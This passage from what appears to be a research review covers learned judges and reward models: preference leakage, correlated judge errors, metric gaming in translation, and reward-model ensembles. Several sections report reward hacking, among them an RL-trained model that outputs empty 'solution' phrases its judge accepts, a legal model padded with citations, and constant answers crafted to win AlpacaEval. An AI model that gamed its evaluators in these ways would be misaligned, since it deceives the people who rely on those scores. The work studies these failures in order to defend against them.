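Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested a closely related case. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The preference leakage score compares two judges at a time. A judge's excess is the percentage by which its win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o prefers its own student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's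 student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. The score is the average of the two judges' excesses.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If both judges were equally biased, this would mean that each preferred its own student about 62% of the time. The score depended on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

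| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o and LLaMA, the score was close to zero with both student models tested. The score depends only on differences between the two judges, so this may mean either that neither judge favoured its own student or that both had the same bias.

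The students' style accounted for part of the effect. In a follow-up experiment, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' text, so asking them whether they recognise a response would not detect the problem.

In a variant closer to how a reward model learns, Li and colleagues trained students on a large model's choices between pairs of answers instead of on its answers. The score was only 5.2%. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher whose reward model was trained on GPT-4's ratings and who also uses GPT-4 as the judge. However, the result comes from one student model and one pair of judges, and the study did not select or search for high-scoring students the way best-of-n selects high-scoring responses.

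### Different designs, similar mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements with human labels. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no text, much as a reward model returns only a score. The texts being judged were ordinary ones, such as essays, chatbot replies and answers to chemistry questions.

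On each of the seven sets of texts rated on a scale, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 per model, and checked whether the three LLM judges had given the same wrong rating. The LLM judges repeated Jev's error in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 (86.5%). If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%. These baselines account for how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same human label, so general harshness doesn't explain the difference.

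Human disagreement may explain some of the shared errors. On texts with several raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so some of those judgments may be defensible. An exception was a set of learners' essays, on which the LLM judges repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than chance would predict. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why.

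Rao and Callison-Burch could not identify the cause of the shared errors. Jev's developers do not disclose its training data. The Decider's training code uses a GPT-5.6 model to label some examples, and one of the LLM judges was another GPT-5.6 model, so the Decider may have learned from a model closely related to one of its judges. Replacing the three LLM judges with higher-priced models from the same companies made little difference for Jev, as the new judges repeated 94.8% of its most confident errors.

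## Learned judges that were gamed

The clearest evidence of how selection affects a learned judge's reliability comes from machine translation, where researchers have scored steered output with the metric used to select it, with other metrics and with human ratings.

Older translation metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Neural metrics, such as COMET, are networks trained to predict human quality ratings, so they closely resemble reward models.

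### Translations with the wrong year

A common way to steer a translation system with a metric is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. As in best-of-n, the system samples a set S of translations of a source sentence x and returns the candidate h with the highest value of

score(h) = (1/|S|) · Σ u(x, h, h′)

Here u is the metric, and the sum runs over the translations h′ in S, each of which stands in for a human reference.

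Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this procedure to look for faults in COMET. They sampled 100 translations of each of about 2,000 news sentences, between German and English in both directions, and compared the translations chosen with COMET to those chosen with chrF++, a variant of chrF. One source sentence gives 1970 as the year a musician left his band, but the translation chosen with COMET gives 1980, although most of the samples in such cases had the right number.

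They then compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and went through the mismatches by hand to remove harmless ones, such as "15:00" for "3 pm":

| Metric used to choose | Numbers that were genuinely wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The candidate samples were the same for all four metrics, so the differences come from the metrics. The newer version of COMET did much worse than the older one. The pattern was similar for people's names, though the gap between COMET and the overlap metrics was smaller and less consistent.

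To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct human translations and recorded how much the 2020 version lowered their scores. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 points on average and changing a name by 0.068, while the same kinds of change to a random noun lowered it by 0.232. The scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, three times the average penalty for a wrong number, so a candidate with the wrong year can outscore a correct one on wording alone. The pattern remained when the metric compared translations with real human references instead of samples, so MBR decoding exposed the weakness but did not cause it.

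Amrhein and Sennrich tried to fix this by training COMET on such errors. They added about 61,000 examples with corrupted numbers or names to some 640,000 original ones, and lowered the target score of each corrupted example. This helped only in part. On a 100-point measure of how well numbers matched the source, scores for translations chosen with the strongest retrained version rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. Translations chosen with BLEU still scored higher, at 93.9 and 91.4.

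On average, the retrained versions' correlation with human rankings of translation systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's. The correlation therefore barely distinguished a metric with the fault from one with less of it, presumably because ordinary translations contain few wrong numbers.

### A competition that other metrics misjudged

A natural response is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested how well this works. They use "metric interference" for any evaluation in which the metric that influenced the output, or a related one, also marks it. Their translation model, Tower-v2-7B, produced 20 candidates for each English sentence, and MBR decoding chose a Chinese translation:

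| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 39.14 |

BLEURT, XCOMET and MetricX are also neural metrics. A researcher who selected output with COMET and checked it with XCOMET or MetricX would have reported a confirmed gain. BLEURT would have shown a small loss, and BLEU a drop of more than four points. According to an earlier study, a gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people will prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this figure is probably too high for output selected with COMET.

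We can't tell from the scores alone which metrics were right. Better evidence comes from the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition in which people also rate the entries. One entry used a larger Tower model and chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The organisers' preliminary ranking averaged two neural metrics other than COMET, MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, which a careful researcher might have thought was a sufficient cross-check.

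The metrics more likely exaggerated a real gain from steering than rewarded worse translations, since human raters have repeatedly preferred MBR decoding with neural metrics to ordinary decoding. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared metrics with human ratings and similarly found that neural metrics overrated the translations MBR decoding had chosen, including those chosen with a different neural metric.

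Pombal and colleagues also measured how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons between the COMET-steered entry and its rivals. For each pair of systems, they calculated one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. The metric's agreement with the human ratings is 1 minus the gap between the two p-values. For example, if the human p-value is 0.30 and the metric's is 0.02, the agreement is 0.72. The measure therefore penalises a metric for overstating the evidence that two systems differ, as well as for ranking them wrongly.

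| Metric | All rival systems | High-quality rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which chose the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Replacing COMET with another neural metric did not help. The overlap metric chrF, which shares no training data with COMET, did far worse than any of the neural metrics. A judge that is unrelated to the guiding metric is of little use if it measures quality badly.

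The paper's remedy, MintAdjust, first learns how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that no metric had selected. It then uses the other metrics to predict what COMET would have given the steered translations if it had not influenced them. MintAdjust reached 0.685 against high-quality rivals and 0.828 overall, a small improvement over plain COMET. The other metrics' scores are inflated too, and part of that inflation remains in the corrected scores.

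LLM judges were no better as selectors. When Prometheus 2, a language model trained to evaluate text, chose Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06. Scores from InstructScore, another LLM judge, improved slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Without human ratings, these results show only that both LLM judges disagreed with both translation metrics about whether the translations improved.

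### High scores for broken Icelandic

Overlap metrics pointed to a problem in several of these experiments. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) found that whether these metrics can be trusted depends on the language. The paper applied best-of-n with up to 1,024 candidates to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, using CometKiwi, a neural metric that works without a reference translation, as the proxy. The final evaluation left out CometKiwi and used BLEU, chrF++ and several neural metrics that do need references.

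For six widely used language pairs, the neural metrics kept rising as n grew. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. Four bilingual annotators rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 passages for each model size:

| Model size (parameters) | Average rating, n = 1 | Average rating, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
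| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The annotators' ratings improved at every model size, which is good evidence that the learned proxy worked here. BLEU and chrF++ would have been misleading, because the annotators often rated a small model with many candidates above a larger model with one, and those metrics never did. The sample is small, though, and it would be rash to conclude that the largest model beat the human reference translations, which the annotators rated at 73.5.

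In English-to-Icelandic translation, by contrast, BLEU and chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics again rose steadily with n. Tan and colleagues found severe mixing of unrelated languages, such as Chinese, into the Icelandic output. In one example, a passage about the oversight of jails became a string of words, most of which only look Icelandic. CometKiwi scored the single sample at 0.298 and the best of four at 0.311.

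Both of those CometKiwi scores are low, which correctly reflects the poor quality of the text. But a comparison between decoding methods reports the change in score, and the change was positive. Nobody collected human ratings for Icelandic, where the damage was obvious. BLEU fell for both Japanese and Icelandic, but only the Icelandic translations had become worse, and people had to read the translations to find that out.

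### Toxicity scores that stopped meaning toxicity

Detoxification steers a language model away from abusive text. The usual judge is a classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a passage toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared several methods, some of which act only during generation, using both automatic scores and human raters. Simple methods were enough to lower the automatic scores. After strong detoxification, however, the raters often found text harmless that the classifier still scored as highly toxic.

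Part of this can happen without anyone exploiting the classifier. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic passages and 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, about two thirds of the flagged passages are toxic. If steering cuts the toxic share to 1%, only about 15% are. Most of the same classifier's high scores are then errors, so a method that lowers the score further is mainly removing harmless text.

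Some of that harmless text was about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Welbl and colleagues found that detoxified models covered such texts less well than before. A classifier can easily learn to associate a group's name with abuse, because abusive comments often mention it. The average toxicity score doesn't measure this loss, since text that the model no longer writes is never scored, so they had to test the models on such texts directly.

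### Long answers, constant answers and empty answers

Length is the best-known bias of learned judges for chat. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the features that language models exploit to raise their reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such features are so common because a single score that summarises many qualities retains the easily measured ones, and because writing more is easier for a model than reasoning better.

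The effect can be large on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers to calculate a win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or verbose and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

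Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model being tested, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then recalculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. For example, if greater length adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, a model otherwise equal to the baseline wins 69% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on a public chatbot arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

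Huang and colleagues report that their training method raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 5.2% to 8.0%, and the length-controlled rate by 2.9% to 6.1%. Some of the ordinary gain probably came from longer answers, though most of it seems to remain after correcting for length. The correction can penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete, and it does not adjust for headings, emojis or a confident tone.

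An answer written to mislead a learned judge can also earn a high score. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model" that answered every instruction with the same fixed text. The text was unrelated to the instructions and exploited the way AlpacaEval 2.0 presents answers to its judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on that benchmark. Similar constant answers scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with LLM judges. The researchers designed the text without access to the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping test questions secret would not have prevented this attack.

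This was a deliberate attack, and best-of-n with an ordinary language model is very unlikely to produce such a text by chance. The result is little evidence of how often LLM judges misjudge honest answers, but it does show that useless answers can get a high win rate.

Trivial text has also fooled judges by accident. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that decide whether an answer matches a reference solution. These judges often accepted a lone punctuation mark, or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one, as a correct answer. The weakness was discovered during reinforcement learning, when a language model stopped solving problems and produced only such phrases because the judge rewarded them.

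Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by training it on answers that were cut off after the opening and labelled as wrong. This nearly eliminated false acceptances of the texts they tested. Like the retraining of COMET, the repair addressed a known fault and doesn't guarantee that there are no others. The judges accepted wrong answers even though they were given a correct reference answer, so an LLM's comparison of an answer with a key is much weaker evidence than an exact match.

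### Lawyerly text without an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, which give an unusually clear measure of quality. The reward was a weighted sum of the counts of citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), each measured relative to the original model's output. It ignored whether the answer was right. Because this reward is a fixed formula and not a learned judge, the case shows what happens if a judge rewards only surface features, but it doesn't show that any real reward model is that bad.

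| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The number of correct answers fell from 160 to 23. The reward rose throughout training, while measured correctness, which counted missing answers as neutral, stayed flat.

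Most of the collapse came from missing answers rather than wrong ones. The model could write at most 256 tokens per response, but the reward kept rising with length until about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses therefore grew until they hit the limit, which cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk describe the model as avoiding commitment, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a learned reluctance to answer from a lack of space. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this.

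It is also unclear whether its legal reasoning suffered. Of the 35 questions it did answer, it got 66% right, compared with 56% before training. On a smaller set, it answered only five questions and got one right.

They also tested a structural check of whether a citation's case name, volume, year and page numbers are plausible. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses on the smaller set passed. The check could not establish whether the cases exist, because that requires a legal database.

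### Which failures a second learned judge would have caught

| Failure | Would a second learned judge have caught it? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers in translations chosen with COMET | Uncertain; both versions of COMET had the fault | Reading the output, then counting mismatches |
| Exaggerated ranking in the 2024 translation competition | No; two other neural metrics supported it | Human ratings |
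| Mixed languages in Icelandic | No; all the neural metrics tested rose | Word overlap and reading |
| Harmless text flagged as toxic | Probably not, if it had learned from similar comments | Human ratings |
| Longer answers rated as better | Only if it did not reward length too | Changing the length on purpose |
| One constant answer to every instruction | Possibly, if it presented answers differently | Researchers built it deliberately |
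| Empty answers accepted as correct | Sometimes; judges differed in how easily they were fooled | A collapse during training |
| Legal responses without an answer | Yes, if it checked for an answer | An answer key |

A second learned judge would have been most likely to miss failures that look like ordinary progress. In the translation competition, the winning entry had no obvious defects, and the judges that agreed on its rank were trained on similar human ratings. A second judge has a better chance of catching cruder failures, such as a constant or missing answer, because it only needs to avoid one specific mistake.

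Simple checks could have caught several of these failures without a judgement of overall quality. A program can test whether the years in a translation match the source, whether a response contains an answer, or whether a system gives the same reply to every prompt. But someone has to think of the right check first, and Amrhein and Sennrich started counting wrong numbers only after they had read the translations.

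## Using several reward models as a cross-check

Because one extra judge can miss the same fault as the guiding model, it seems natural to add several. The panel can choose the output, for example when best-of-n returns the response with the highest average score from five reward models, or it can score an output that another model has chosen. A reward model that helped to choose a response can't then score it independently, because selection favours responses that this model overrates.

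### Rules for combining scores

A panel that chooses outputs needs a rule for turning several scores into one. The simplest rule takes the mean. The median takes the middle score, so a single extreme score has little effect on it. The minimum takes the lowest score and ignores the rest. An uncertainty-penalised score starts from the mean and subtracts something for disagreement:

penalised score = mean − λ · variance

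Here the variance is between the models' scores for one response, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| B: poor, but one model overrates it | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 5.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
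| C: excellent, but one model underrates it | 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.6, −0.5 | 1.30 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.89 |
| D: poor, but all five overrate it | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

If the candidates are A, B and C, the mean picks B, the median picks C, and the two cautious rules pick A. If D is also a candidate, every rule picks D.

All the rules except the mean also need the models' scores to share a common zero, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

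*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger, 2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the penalised score in a public version of Gao's experiment. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. Best-of-n used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

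With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but Coste and colleagues saw no fall with the minimum or the penalised score.

Those percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, and the win rates are more modest. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single proxy's choice on 57.8% of prompts for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalised score. With the largest proxies, the figures were 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the penalised score. Using an ensemble therefore mattered much more than the rule for combining its scores. Four members did about as well as five, and three did noticeably worse.

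Picking one good reward model in advance is also hard. Among the single proxies, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

This experiment is favourable to ensembles. As in Gao's experiment, the gold model's errors do not count, and averaging removes the kind of error that comes from a random seed. Coste and colleagues also chose λ = 0.5 because it gave the best results, though they found that most reasonable values worked well. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose reward models learned from human comparisons, found faults that every ensemble member rewarded.

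### The effective number of judges

How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Suppose there are J judges, each with an error of variance s², and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of their mean error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances and divides the total by J²:

Var(mean error) = (1/J²) · (J·s² + J(J − 1)·r·s²) = s²(1/J + (J − 1)r/J)

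For independent judges, r is 0 and the variance is s²/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean error would have the same variance as the panel's:

effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
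| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

The effective number of judges stays below 1/r, however many are added. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples in which people from the same household or village give similar answers.

When a panel of reward models chooses outputs, a smaller error in its mean score leads to better choices. In the earlier normal model, with quality and error variances of 1, best-of-16 with a single reward model raises true quality by 1.25. Using the mean of five reward models raises it by 1.62 if their errors are independent and by 1.40 if their errors correlate at 0.5. Adding more models at that correlation cannot raise the gain above 1.45. More generally, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the difference in expected reward between two aligned models by the distance between the reward functions used to align them. This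 supports averaging, which shortens the distance to the true reward, but only to the extent that the errors cancel.

The same example shows why a reward model that helped choose the output is a poor judge of it. When a panel of five models with an error correlation of 0.5 chooses the output, the true gain is 1.40, but each member's score rises by 2.24. The score from an outside model whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each member's would rise by 2.10. Even if all the errors were independent, a member's score would rise by 1.94 for a true gain of 1.62, because its own error makes up a fifth of the panel's. An outside model's score would then rise by the true gain on average.

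Reserving some reward models to evaluate the result lowers the true gain only slightly. With six models and an error correlation of 0.5, using all six to choose outputs gives a true gain of 1.41, while using three gives 1.37 and leaves the other three for evaluation.

The effective number is less informative for a panel that marks outputs. In the normal model, a marker whose errors correlate at 0.5 with those of a single guide gives an average gain of 1.87 from best-of-16 when the true gain is 1.25. Averaging the scores of ten such markers also gives 1.87 on average, so adding markers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

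### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, natural language inference, each model was given two sentences and had to classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main dataset had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

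The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. To measure how much this correlation reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, equally often and on items of similar difficulty, but independently of each other. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best member. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying that judge requires human labels.

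Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had a mean error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean error correlation to 0.456. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel.

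Some of the correlation probably comes from ambiguous items, where the majority label is a doubtful standard. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose to 2.67, still far below nine. By a similar calculation, panels of ten people had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8.

This is mostly a classification task on ordinary text that nobody had selected for a high score. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, whose items are pairs of chatbot responses, and found an effective number of 1.99. No reward model had steered those responses either, so the correlation on steered output could be quite different.

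### Newer judges and larger panels

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement on preference pairs with more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the right response on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was 1.41 rather than three. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of about 0.2 and an effective number of about 3.5, but they were right only 63% of the time on average.

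Mixing strong and weak judges gave the highest effective number but not always the most accurate verdicts. A panel of six frontier models and five open-weight ones had an effective number of 3.83, and its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs. The three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.41. On 300 pairs about safety, however, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Choosing judges only by effective number could therefore produce a less accurate panel.

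Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same kind of inference task as Kohli and found effective numbers of judges between 1.97 and 2.23. The result also depends on what the panel estimates. When the panels had to match the full spread of human labels on each item, they were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly drawn human labels. In panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and made the majority vote slightly more accurate.

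Repeated votes from one model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972 for juries of repeated votes from Qwen3 models, so even an unlimited number of such votes would count as barely more than one independent vote.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations had an effective number of about 2.6, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. An addition can also improve a panel without measurably changing its effective number. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) added evidence from running software tests to panels that judged code. The effective number did not change measurably, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on the cases that one vote had decided.

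Correlated judges also distort significance tests. Ten judges that each compare two systems on 100 prompts produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples and found that, in the most affected category, a test that pooled all the votes found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each prompt as one observation found one in 52%. A confidence interval for a panel's verdict should therefore treat each prompt as one observation.

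### Why disagreement does not reveal shared error

Researchers would like to detect errors without outside labels, and disagreement within the panel seems an obvious warning sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what disagreement can and cannot measure. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives a response the score

gⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is judge j's own error. (A constant for each judge and prompt drops out when the judges' scales are properly aligned.) Averaging leaves c untouched and shrinks the rest:

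Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Now measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. Both q and c are the same for every judge, so they cancel:

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement therefore contains no trace of the shared error. Take two panels of five judges, each judge with a total error variance of 1:

| Panel | Shared error Var(c) | Own error Var(u) | Average disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
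|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with mostly the same errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Judges with independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The panel with five times as much disagreement has less than a quarter of the other panel's error variance. Discarding responses on which the judges disagree would remove many harmless cases and keep those on which all the judges make the same error. The penalised score also fails to detect these shared errors, which is why it picked response D in the first table.

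More elaborate statistics cannot separate true quality from an error common to all the judges. If every judge gives lists an extra point, lists may be better or the judges may share a bias. The earlier comparison of one proxy with one gold model had the same ambiguity, and Afrin and Shihab prove that it remains for a panel of any size. Adding a quantity h to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, for any h that varies between responses and averages zero. Separating quality from shared error therefore requires an anchor from outside the panel or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

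They then ask how much damage the remaining error can do when a system picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. Assume that errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and let v be the variance of the panel's mean error. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2 · v · log n)

On average, the selected response also falls short of the best candidate by at most twice this amount. For five judges with error variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6. At n = 16, the limit on overstatement is then 1.82, while the actual overstatement under the normal model is 0.84. The limit on the shortfall is even looser. In simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and n, the average shortfall never exceeded 12% of its limit.

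### Five reward models against one

Afrin and Shihab tested real panels of reward models on GSM8K mathematics problems, whose exact answers show which responses are correct. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five public reward models scored the answers, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They compared all 31 panels that can be formed from these five models and held out 120 problems for the final test.

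The five-model panel's scores were clearly less inflated than a single reward model's, but its choices were only slightly better. On average, the panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the selected answer's score by 0.107 less (0.080 to 0.139).

No other rule for combining the five scores was distinguishable from the plain mean. With 32 candidates, the mean selected a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the penalised score and a weighting based on the error covariances each selected one on 13. The single reward model that had done best on separate calibration problems selected one on nine. An ideal selector would have found a correct answer on 44 problems, and every method missed most of these.

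Fitting weights to correct answers has helped elsewhere, as when Wang and colleagues calibrated the SLOP method. They point out that the best weights depend on the correlation between experts as well as on each expert's quality. The 120 problems that Afrin and Shihab used for fitting may have been too few to estimate those correlations well.

The test also used a weak generator. It was right only about 3% of the time, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The results come from one task and one generator, so they provide little evidence about a strong model answering open-ended questions.

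### Correcting for a noisy anchor

Outside mathematics, researchers often use another learned judge as the anchor, and that judge makes errors too. If the anchor gives a score of q + η instead of q, each judge's measured error is its real error minus η. Because η is the same for every judge, independent noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

Afrin and Shihab propose a correction with two anchors, whose errors are η₁ and η₂. They measure the panel's error once against each anchor and take the covariance between the two measurements:

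Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

Here e is the panel's mean error. The equation holds if η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of e. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while the two-anchor method gave 0.623.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy with learned anchors. If both anchors and all the judges overrate lists by the same amount, the shared bias cancels out of the estimate when a judge is measured against an anchor, and the panel could look accurate despite it. An exact answer check makes a better anchor because it doesn't have a reward model's biases.

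In a separate run, Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model as possible anchors. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight responses to each prompt. On mathematics problems, the two anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so a response that one anchor scored highly tended to get a lower score from the other. A researcher who used only one of them as the gold model would not have seen this disagreement. The scores alone do not show which anchor was closer to human preferences.

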